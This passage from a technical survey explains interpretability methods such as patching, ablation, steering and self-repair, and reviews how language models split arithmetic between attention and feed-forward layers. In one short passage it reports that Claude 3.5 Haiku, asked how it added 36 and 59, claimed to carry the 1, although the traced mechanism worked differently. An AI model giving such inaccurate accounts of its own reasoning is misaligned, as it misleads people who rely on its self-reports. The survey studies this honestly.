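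Noising and denoising also give different results in real models, and the difference grows as the two prompts become less alike. When the prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL.

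### The indirect effect, worked through

Stolfo and colleagues patch between two questions with different numbers and summarise the result in one figure. Call the source question's result r and the target question's result r′. P is a probability in the normal run on the target question, and P* is the same probability after the patch. The indirect effect is

IE = ½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

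The first term measures the relative gain of the source's answer, and the second measures the loss of the target's answer. The formula therefore averages a denoising result for one question with a noising result for the other.

Suppose that a patch raises P(r) from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers P(r′) from 0.60 to 0.20. The first term is 0.28/0.02 = 14, the second is 0.40/0.20 = 2, and IE is 8. If P(r) had started at 0.002 instead, the first term would be 149 and IE about 75, even though the patched model's probabilities would be the same. Neither term can go below −1, but neither has an upper limit, so a few questions on which r had a very low probability before the patch can dominate an average.

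Differences in log probability are less sensitive to this. The two changes in natural log probability average 1.9 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. Stolfo and colleagues also ran their analysis with log-probability differences and reached the same conclusions, so the inflation doesn't seem to have determined which components they identified.

As a control, Stolfo and colleagues also swap a component's output between two questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If the component represents only the result, the swap should change little. If it represents the numbers being added, the swap can disrupt the calculation, since later layers may receive the 25 from one question along with the 18 from the other. They compare this control with the ordinary test to separate the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward blocks.

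### Editing one connection, or pushing in one direction

Patching a head changes the input of everything after it, while path patching limits the change to one receiver. To test whether a head in layer 13 affects the answer through the feed-forward block of layer 20, a researcher takes that block's normal input, subtracts the head's output from this run and adds its output from the source run. The block's new output then enters the stream, and later layers respond to it as usual. If the answer changes, that is evidence that the connection between the head and the block matters, which is more specific than evidence that either component matters. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, point out that path patching still doesn't isolate a single route from prompt to answer, because it alters a set of paths that share the edited connection. In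 the example, the block's new output could affect the logits directly or through layer 25.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the stream at some layer,

h′ = h + αv

often at every token the model generates. A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt, and α sets the strength and sign. Steering can support the claim that acting at a place changes the answer. It gives little support to the claim that the model normally does its work there, because a large enough α will disrupt almost anything. A convincing test varies α and also tries random directions of the same length.

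Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place ablation, patching and steering on a single scale. Take a neuron with the value a on one prompt and a′ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Let m be the average of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 is a complete swap. Doses below −1 go further than a complete swap, as strong steering does.

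Suppose that a neuron has the value 3 when a sum involves a carry and 1 when it doesn't. On a sum with a carry, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. This gives later layers a stronger "no carry" signal than a sum without a carry would, instead of removing the information about the carry. On a sum without a carry, the dose is +2, which exaggerates the signal the neuron already gives. Zero ablation can therefore act as steering at an unchosen strength, and its effect can differ between two sums simply because the dose differs.

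### Damage that is not lost reasoning

Zeroing can also disrupt the rest of the network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* warns that an ablation may create a combination of activations that no input could produce and that the model was not trained to handle. The study examined one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. The final normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on about 91 percent of these tokens after resample ablation, 99 percent after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. Zeroing another head, in the last attention layer, sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting that token. The paper recommends avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or using path patching.

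Unlike substituting an average, patching always gives a component an output that it produces on some prompt. But patching still combines one component's response to "12 × 5" with the rest of the network's response to "12 × 8", a combination that never occurs in normal use.

Another common mistake is to treat broken text as lost reasoning. This is especially likely when a researcher skips a layer throughout a long solution. Suppose the skip gives each generated token a 1 percent chance of derailing the text. A five-token trivia answer would stay intact 95 percent of the time, but a 200-token solution only 13 percent of the time. The layer would look specific to mathematics even though the damage per token was the same for both tasks. A control task should therefore require answers of similar length. Reading the altered solutions also helps, because a fluent solution with one wrong product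 is much better evidence of lost arithmetic than a page of repeated words.

Even when the changed network still writes fluently but makes errors, the result needs a comparison. If removing ten heads lowers accuracy by 20 points, that means little until we know how much removing ten random heads from the same layers would lower it. A fair comparison also has to account for how many changes the researcher tried. If a researcher skips each of 28 layers in turn, the skip that lowers accuracy most will stand out in almost any network, so the researcher should test that layer again on problems that weren't used to choose it.

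### Redundancy and self-repair

Tests that remove one component at a time can also miss components that matter. Suppose two layers each add 3 to the logit of "96", and without them the wrong answer "86" would lead by 2. With both layers, "96" leads by 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Removing either one leaves "96" ahead by 1, so the model's answer does not change, but removing both changes the answer to "86". Counting right answers after removing one layer at a time would therefore miss both layers. Measuring the logits would detect each layer's effect in this example, because removing either one cuts the lead from 4 to 1.

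But removing a part that contributes to the output doesn't always reduce the lead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe a toy network in which one part contributes u and another contributes nothing as long as the first is working. If the first part is removed, the second contributes u instead, so the output stays the same.

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers partly compensated for a removed layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or feed-forward block with its output on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer contributed directly to the model's preferred token. When they removed an attention layer that supported this token, a later attention layer could support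 it more. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. Dropout cannot be the cause here, because this model was trained without it.

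*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The effect appeared in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model did better without the head.

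The study attributes perhaps 30 percent of the effect to the final normalisation. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Calling this repair is a little misleading, because no other component has taken over the head's function.

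Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. They worked with true-or-false questions in four instruction-tuned models, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied these core neurons gradually and measured how much later neurons and other directions contributed. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. What they found was close to a straight line,

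E(λ) = own + γλ

where γ is negative if the later component opposes the core neurons. Of the 81 downstream directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights that already opposed the core in the normal run. The normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response.

The straight lines are good evidence about these components, but the experiments cover only a one-word verdict at a single position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Results from a much-studied task in GPT-2 Small are more mixed. The model has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads do much of the copying. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that removing all three lowers the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28.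 Removing eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects added together.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the backup heads individually. Removing the three main heads increased one backup head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31, roughly as one would expect of a reserve. Another head went from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, which fits the idea of a counterweight. Three others had about the same effect with or without the main heads. A single explanation seems unlikely to cover all the backup heads.

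The practical remedy is to remove components together, but there are enormously many combinations. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by removing a known set of heads, then measuring how much more damage each remaining head's removal does than it did in the intact model. This identified the backup heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. For an unusually strict control, they generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to task performance and how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets instead gave a score of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

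Strong redundancy isn't universal, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched again with the same method and found no compact backup. None of these self-repair experiments used arithmetic. So if removing one layer during a calculation has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the layer is unimportant, unless the researcher has also removed it together with others.

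### Which methods recover arithmetic circuits

Patching every connection in a large model takes too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects. Attribution patching multiplies the difference between a component's two outputs by the gradient of the answer's score, which is the rate at which the score responds to small changes:

estimated effect = (source output − target output) · gradient

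This method approximates the network's response as linear. A version with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs, which is slower but more accurate.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare such methods by the circuits they find, a circuit being a set of components and the connections between them. The benchmark gives every connection outside the circuit its value from a counterfactual prompt and checks how much of the model's behaviour survives:

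f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer, N is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If m is 6 for the whole model, −4 with everything replaced and 5 for the circuit, then f = 9/10. The final score is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

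The arithmetic task is to add and subtract numbers of up to two digits. Mueller and colleagues ran it only on Llama-3.1-8B, because the other suitable models split numbers into separate digits.

| Method | Distance on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, with integrated gradients | 0.00 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 |
| The same, with mean values as replacements | 0.07 |
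| Attribution patching of whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.18 |
| Information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.28 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 |

Exact patching is missing from the arithmetic results because it would have taken too long. Methods that score connections did far better than those that score whole components, partly because the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. Counterfactual replacements also have an advantage over mean replacements here, because the benchmark's own test uses counterfactuals.

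The near-perfect scores are less informative about very small circuits. Each score is an average over circuits that keep anywhere from almost none to all of the connections, so the smallest circuits have little effect on it. A method whose circuits failed completely below half a percent of the connections and worked perfectly above that would still score about 0.005. A good score also shows only that a circuit is enough to keep the right answer ahead of one alternative, and other circuits might be enough too.

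In an update that Arad and colleagues reported in November 2025, the strongest new entry on arithmetic discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. It scored 0.01, no better than the original leaders. On the benchmark's other measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer, it scored 1.04, compared with 0.99. The older methods had therefore left little room for improvement on bare two-digit sums.

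Identifying what a circuit computes proved much harder. The benchmark's second track tests whether a chosen part of a vector represents the carry in a sum. In one example, the model reads 17 + 25, which has a carry, but that part of the vector is replaced with its value from 30 + 47, which has none. If the part represents the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method trained a set of directions to pass this kind of test, but in Llama-3.1-8B's best layer the answer matched the prediction only 65 percent of the time. When the same model was tested for the part that represents the answer to easy multiple-choice science questions, the best score was 100 percent. The method may have missed the carry, or the model may not add the way people learn to at school.

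## One calculation: how attention and feed-forward blocks divide the work

When a model answers "How much is 25 plus 7?", attention could bring the two numbers separately to the question mark, where feed-forward blocks would add them. Alternatively, the model could work out the sum at the "7", and attention could then bring the result to the question mark. Most studies of single calculations favour the first account, which researchers often summarise by saying that attention moves information and feed-forward blocks compute.

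### The path of a sum through GPT-J

Stolfo and colleagues gave this account its first detailed support in 2023. They worked mainly with GPT-J and wrote 50 pairs of questions for each template and operation. For each pair, they patched every attention layer and feed-forward block in turn, at every token, and measured the indirect effect, which is how far the patch moved the model's answer towards the answer to the other question.

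Only a few places had large effects. One was the first layer's feed-forward block at the two numbers. This block is almost bound to matter, since replacing its output changes which numbers the later layers work with. The others were attention in layers 11 to 18 and the feed-forward blocks around layer 20, both at the last token. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the attention band covers relative depths of about 0.4 to 0.67. For pairs with the same numbers but different operations, such as the sum and the product of 11 and 7, the sites at the last token stayed the same and the early site moved to the word for the operation.

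These effects alone don't show whether a component represents the operands or the result, because changing the operands usually changes the result too. The control therefore uses problems with different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both make 32. Only a component that represents the operands should still have a large effect when the result stays the same.

Attention seemed to carry the operands, because its effect had much the same profile across layers in both tests, with a peak at layer 13. Among the feed-forward blocks, the largest effects were in layers 19 and 20 when the results differed, and in layers 14 to 18 when the results were equal. So the earlier of these blocks probably still handle the operands, and the later ones add information about the result.

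To compare models, Stolfo and colleagues calculated the share of the total feed-forward effect that came from the second half of the network at the last token. A share is safer to compare than the raw effect, because the raw effects are on different scales in the two tests. When the results are equal, both terms of the indirect effect concern the same token and partly cancel.

| Model and task | Share, results differ | Share, results equal |
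|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, numbers as digits | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat, a LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, three numbers | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 24.7% | 13.6% |

The late blocks matter less for some other answers. When GPT-J only had to fetch a number from the prompt ("Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?"), their share was 8.7 percent, and for factual questions it was 4.2 percent. Fetching is the more useful comparison with arithmetic, because the model outputs a number in both tasks.

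This control can't distinguish a block that represents 32 from one that represents only "ends in 2", a limit that turned out to matter. Two questions with the same result also share every property of that result, such as ending in 2 or lying between 30 and 40.

### Harder sums and weaker models

The last two rows of the table come from questions such as "What is the difference between 20 and the ratio between 12 and 3?" GPT-J answered fewer than 10 percent of these correctly, so Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Pythia model on a small set of them, which brought its accuracy to about 40 percent. Before fine-tuning, the last layer at the last token was the only site outside the early layers with a clear effect. After fine-tuning, a clear effect appeared at the middle-to-late feed-forward site, as in two-number sums.

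This suggests that the site develops along with the ability. But the evidence that the site holds the result is much weaker for three-number questions than for two-number questions. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the share in both columns, so the share with different results was still only about twice the share with equal results, compared with more than seven times for two-number questions in the same model. One possible reason is that three-number questions can have the same answer but different intermediate steps. For example, 20 − 12/3 and 18 − 10/5 both equal 16, but the ratios are 4 and 2, so swapping a block that represents the ratio would still disrupt the answer.

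*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* makes the stronger claim that models that are good at arithmetic have a clear division of labour and weaker ones do not. The paper compares GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97 percent of additions with numbers below 100 and 79 percent of additions with larger numbers, while GPT-2 XL solved 8 percent of the first set and none of the second.

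In GPT-NeoX-20B, logit-lens readings at the last token differed sharply after attention and after the feed-forward blocks. The first operand was the top token after attention in at least one layer for 49 percent of prompts, and the second operand was for 45 percent. Neither was among the top tokens after any feed-forward block. The correct sum of small numbers appeared as early as layer 26 and became the top token around layers 32 to 34 of 44. For larger numbers, the correct sum became the top token only in the last layer. In GPT-2 XL, the readings after attention and after the feed-forward blocks were similar, and the operands appeared in both.

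The claim about weaker models is based on this one comparison. The main text presents it as a finding, but the appendix with the GPT-2 XL results presents it only as a suspicion. GPT-NeoX-20B has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, so the two models differ in much more than arithmetic. GPT-2 XL also got nearly every sum wrong, so its readings can't show whether the missing division of work caused the failure.

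The paper also illustrates why lens readings need checking by intervention. In the larger additions, information about the operator had evidently reached the last token long before the lens displayed it as a plus sign. The plus sign became the dominant token after attention at layer 37, but replacing the attention output at layer 14 with one from a subtraction cut the probability of the right answer by more than 30 percent.

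The same caution applies to the paper's proposal that the model treats addition as a function with one operand as its argument. The paper bases this on the finding that in 64 percent of cases, only one of the two operands ever became the top token. As the paper acknowledges, the other operand may have been present in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

### The heads that carry the numbers

Stolfo and colleagues treated all the heads in a layer as a single unit. Later studies examined the heads separately and found that very few matter for a given sum. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports that under 5 percent of heads are tied to arithmetic. Among the most important heads, 13.11 (layer 13, head 11) and 12.22 attend mainly to the numbers, while 14.2 and 11.8 attend to symbols and words for the operation, such as "+" and "plus". Feed-forward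 blocks from layer 17 to layer 28 then gradually move the prediction towards the answer.

*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports a similar proportion for Llama-7B. The study set each of the model's 1,024 heads to zero in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, so at most 48 heads, or 4.7 percent, had a larger effect. Only three removals lowered accuracy by 10 points or more. Removing head 22 of layer 17 caused the largest drop, from 74.8 to 53.4 percent overall and from 96.8 to 42.9 percent on addition. Removing head 19 of layer 14 lowered accuracy by 12 points overall but only about 4 on addition, so different operations depend on different heads. Because the study removed only one head at a time, and another head may compensate for the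 missing one, the count could understate how many heads take part.

The clearest evidence of what these heads carry comes from Llama3-8B, which Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). Their prompts have four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", and the model must answer at the equals sign. They located a circuit by patching, then replaced everything outside it with average outputs. With all the feed-forward blocks in place, 6 of the 1,024 heads were enough to keep the correct answer's logit at or near the top for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20.

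The model uses the same three attention heads for all four operations. Head 21 of layer 16 attends to the first number, head 13 of layer 15 to the second, and head 2 of layer 2 to the operator. Each head moves information from the token it attends to to the position of the equals sign.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the model instead computes the answer at the position of the second number. Attention can bring information about "226 −" to the position of "68", so the vector there could already contain 158, and head 13 of layer 15 could be carrying that. They removed all the earlier attention that brings information to this position, and the circuit worked as well as before. The head must therefore be carrying information about the 68 alone, and the subtraction must happen after that information arrives.

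*All for One* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by restricting the whole network. The study suppresses input-specific computation in the initial layers, limits the routes for passing information between tokens in the next few layers, and allows computation only at the last token in the remaining layers. The restricted network still had high accuracy on a wide variety of direct calculations. The last token needed information from the other tokens in only a few middle layers, and the meaningful computation happened late in the network.

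This shows that late computation at the last token is enough, though an unrestricted model might also use other routes. The result applies only to plain calculations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that the restricted network failed on word problems and code, where the model probably has to process the text further before it can fetch the right numbers.

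### Feed-forward neurons as rough rules

Once the operands are at the last token, the model still has to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues found that no single neuron does this. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons,

m = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

where sₙ is the activation of neuron n and vₙ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion. The activation determines when the neuron contributes, and the fixed vector determines which tokens it favours.

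Neuron 12,439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its fixed vector raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =" it therefore raises the logit of 158, but also those of 157 and 171. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers between 130 and 160, 158 would be the only number that all three support. Each neuron's rule is too coarse to identify the answer alone, but the correct number gets the highest logit because more neurons support it than support any other number.

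A neuron can follow such a rule without having the exact result. On a plot of the first number against the second, the subtractions with results between 150 and 180 form a diagonal band, and the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to place a problem inside it. The first feed-forward block, which stood out in GPT-J too, seems to supply features of this kind at the number tokens. In Llama3-8B, one of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The attention heads then bring these features to the last token along with the number.

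Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons, or roughly 1.5 percent, in each middle and late layer were enough for the calculation. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one rule about ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands or, for division, small sets of results.

The 91 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the rules are broad. The procedure compares the problems that fit a rule with an equal number of problems on which the neuron contributes most, and accepts the match if the two sets overlap by 60 percent. A rule such as "the first number is even" covers half of all problems, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap by about 50 percent by chance. For narrow rules, such as a range of ten results, a 60 percent overlap is strong evidence.

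Removing the neurons gives better evidence. Setting to zero every neuron that follows one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, on problems that fit the rule, and by less on problems that didn't. In another test, neurons were chosen for each problem from its operands and result alone. Removing 25 such neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B took accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen rule neurons did far less damage. The same difference appeared at the earliest training checkpoint examined, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, so the rules don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

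The rules also help explain wrong answers. On average, problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons together gave the correct answer a little less support.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks made of 30 million "features", each active on few inputs and often easier to interpret than a neuron. They then traced how these features influenced one another on the prompt "calc: 36+59=".

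Two paths ran in parallel. On one, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95. This procedure does not require carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, but when asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

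The feature that combines a 6 with a 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it was active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year, 1995, which is 36 added to 1959 because of when the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this result shows that the mechanism exists but gives little evidence of how widely the model relies on it.

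### Symbols, words and code

The citation example suggests that a model can reuse the same arithmetic components in very different texts. Naganna and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on the rule-like neurons of three Llama models. They wrote each calculation as symbols, a short word problem and Python code, and ranked the neurons separately for each format.

Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the multiplications varied with format, from 65 percent in word problems to 75 percent in symbols and 97 percent in code. Yet within each model, a linear probe first recovered the answer with more than 50 percent accuracy at the same layer in all three formats. This was layer 19 in the 8-billion-parameter model (relative depth 0.61), layer 18 in the 3-billion-parameter model (0.67) and layer 14 in the 1-billion-parameter model (0.93). The smallest model has only 16 layers, so the probe passes 50 percent just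 before the output.

Many of the highest-ranked neurons were also the same across formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and decreased further down the ranking. Naganna and colleagues then kept only the shared neurons in the later layers and set the others to their average activations. Keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough to preserve addition and subtraction almost completely, but multiplication and division needed more. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

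They then looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that a model fails in one format because the shared neurons have the wrong activations, and that it doesn't use a separate circuit for each format. The transfer shows that late neurons write the answer in a form that works in all three formats, but it doesn't explain the failures. Many of these neurons directly promote the result, so copying their activations from a successful run effectively supplies the answer. If the model failed because attention fetched the wrong number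 from a word problem, the transfer would hide that error. The study didn't test attention heads, though earlier evidence suggests they are involved in the failures, since the restricted network in *All for One* stopped working on these same formats.

Shared neurons also don't always follow the same rules. On average, only 30.6 percent belonged to exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, with a high of 53.9 percent for addition. Partial agreement was much more common. The neurons are therefore reusable, but what they respond to can change somewhat with the text around the numbers.

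### Arithmetic inside attention

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the arithmetic to attention, which in the work described so far only delivers information. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, in five phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93", until it got 99.7 percent right. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* found the same model nearly incapable of addition without fine-tuning.

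They measured how much each component's output favours every number from 0 to 519, and split this profile into waves of different lengths. Suppose the answer is 108. A wave with a period of 2 can favour even numbers, and one with a period of 10 can favour numbers that end in 8. Together they favour 98, 108, 118 and so on. A wave with a period of 520 can peak near 108, but it is almost flat there, falling by less than a hundredth of a percent one number away from the peak. Long waves therefore give the answer's rough size and short waves give its last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

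Zhou and colleagues then filtered either the long waves or the short waves (those with periods of about 10 or less) out of the components' outputs. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Filtered outputs | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The feed-forward blocks provide most of the information about the size of the answer. Without the long waves in these blocks, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Attention matters more for the last digit, and without the short waves in attention, the model missed by less than 6.

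But the work is divided less neatly than it appears from the separate rows. Filtering short waves from attention lowered performance by 21 points, filtering them from the feed-forward blocks lowered it by 2, and filtering them from both lowered it by 73. The feed-forward blocks evidently also have information about the last digit, which can largely replace what attention provides. Removing one source at a time would badly understate the feed-forward blocks' role.

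Whether attention really *adds* is harder to establish. In terms of waves, addition requires multiplication, because

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

and attention can multiply, since a head computes weights from some vectors and applies them to others. So a head could in principle work out the last digit of a sum. But the filter only shows that attention's outputs contain information about that digit. Feed-forward blocks at an earlier token, such as the "93", may have computed it, and attention may then have moved it. The test in Llama3-8B excludes this for its four-token prompts, but nobody has run the same test on the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

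The wave pattern also appeared without fine-tuning in Phi-2 and GPT-J when the models were given four worked examples. 93 percent of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10, as one would expect if the last digit comes from a separate source. Pre-training seems to provide the starting point for the pattern. GPT-2 Small reached only 54 percent accuracy when it was trained on addition from scratch, but 100 percent when it started with pre-trained vectors for the number tokens, which already contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

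But the importance of these waves varies between models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of directions in the residual stream so that swapping a model's position along them swaps its answer. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 directions closest to the waves had 84 percent of the full set's effect. In Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model from Google, the corresponding 11 had only 23 percent.

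Attention may also be selective in what it delivers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B into simpler units and identifies a group that is active on prompts such as "36 + 62 =". Each unit fetches only certain operands, following several unrelated rules that closely resemble those found in feed-forward blocks. If a unit fetches a number only when it meets some condition, the number's arrival already indicates that the condition was met. Attention would then do part of the work of sorting numbers by range and ending as it transfers them.

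### Multiplication and longer answers

Juan and colleagues mostly studied addition and subtraction in Gemma4-12B-it, with answers up to 99. For both operations, a probe's ability to read the answer improved sharply around layer 35 of 48, and a single set of 22 directions at layer 43 gave good control over the answer. They excluded multiplication from their main comparison because no single set of directions worked as well for it.

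They broke multiplication into the steps of the school method. For 47 × 6, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and 4 carries over. The tens give 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, and the product is 28 × 10 + 2 = 282. The units step, 42, had its strongest influence around layer 36. The tens step, 28, had a weaker influence that lasted through the later layers. The directions that worked for the units step at layer 36 were less and less similar to those in later layers, so the representation changes with depth.

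One test compared products with the same last two digits but different tens steps, such as 282 and 182. Swapping the relevant directions changed the tens step almost perfectly in the later middle layers but changed the whole written answer much less often, so controlling an intermediate value is evidently not enough to control the product.

Multiplication therefore seems to extend over more of the network than addition does, which fits the larger number of heads that Nikankin and colleagues needed for it in Llama3-8B. Some of the extra spread may come from longer answers, because products in this experiment could have three digits and sums at most two, and Gemma writes each digit as a separate token. The experiment also concerns the residual stream as a whole, so it doesn't show whether attention or the feed-forward blocks do the additional work.

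Attention carries operands in the four-token prompts, but when Gemma writes an answer digit by digit, attention also carries a result the model has already computed. Before Gemma writes the first digit of 52, its stream already contains the whole number. Of the 22 directions, 9 largely determine the next digit, and the other 13 have little immediate effect. Juan and colleagues changed those 13 to match 57. The model still wrote 5, and then 7 became the most likely next digit in 77.6 percent of cases. The change began to influence the second digit at layer 45, when attention at the new position read the information stored at the previous one.

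### How far the division holds

Attention moves information between tokens by design, so the discovery is what it moves. When a model adds or subtracts numbers that each fit in one token, there is strong evidence that a few attention heads bring the operands to the last position, and that middle and late feed-forward blocks at that position write most of the answer. Patching, restricted networks and the removal of neurons all support this, across several families of models.

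The claim that *only* the feed-forward blocks compute is much less secure, partly because several studies looked less closely at attention. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward blocks with features but took the attention patterns from the original model as given, so their method couldn't show how the model computes its attention weights. Naganna and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues examined whole attention heads but looked for rules only in neurons. Zhou and colleagues applied the same filter to attention and feed-forward blocks and found that attention supplied much of the last digit.

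A direct test would combine two of these experiments. In Llama3-8B, a researcher could block the earlier tokens from exchanging information, so that no sum can form there, and then filter the short waves out of attention's output at the equals sign. If the model then got the last digit of its sums wrong but their rough size right, that would mean attention does some of the adding, or at least delivers the operands in a form that leaves the feed-forward blocks less to do.

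## Which layers multi-step problems depend on

To solve a word problem, a model has to choose each calculation, write it down, get it right and use the result later, in a solution that is often a hundred tokens or longer. Researchers usually test which layers this depends on by removing one layer for the whole solution and counting how many final answers are still correct.

### Removing one layer at a time

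Nepal and colleagues tested the base version and three post-trained versions of both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They set each layer's weights to zero in turn, and each time had the model write solutions of up to 8,000 tokens to 1,000 GSM8K problems and the 500 problems in MATH-500.

Removing layer 23 lowered Qwen's accuracy the most, and removing some of its neighbours caused smaller drops. In Llama, the largest drops came from removing layers 15 and 18. Removing one of these critical layers lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent from the baseline, in some cases almost to the level of guessing. Chance can't explain drops this large, even when picking the worst of about 30 layers, since the standard error of an accuracy score on 500 problems is little more than 2 points. The same layers stood out on both test sets, at all five difficulty levels of MATH-500 and across its subjects.

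A few other layers were just as indispensable. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text. Some of Llama's last layers were also sensitive to removal. These results are not evidence about mathematics in particular.

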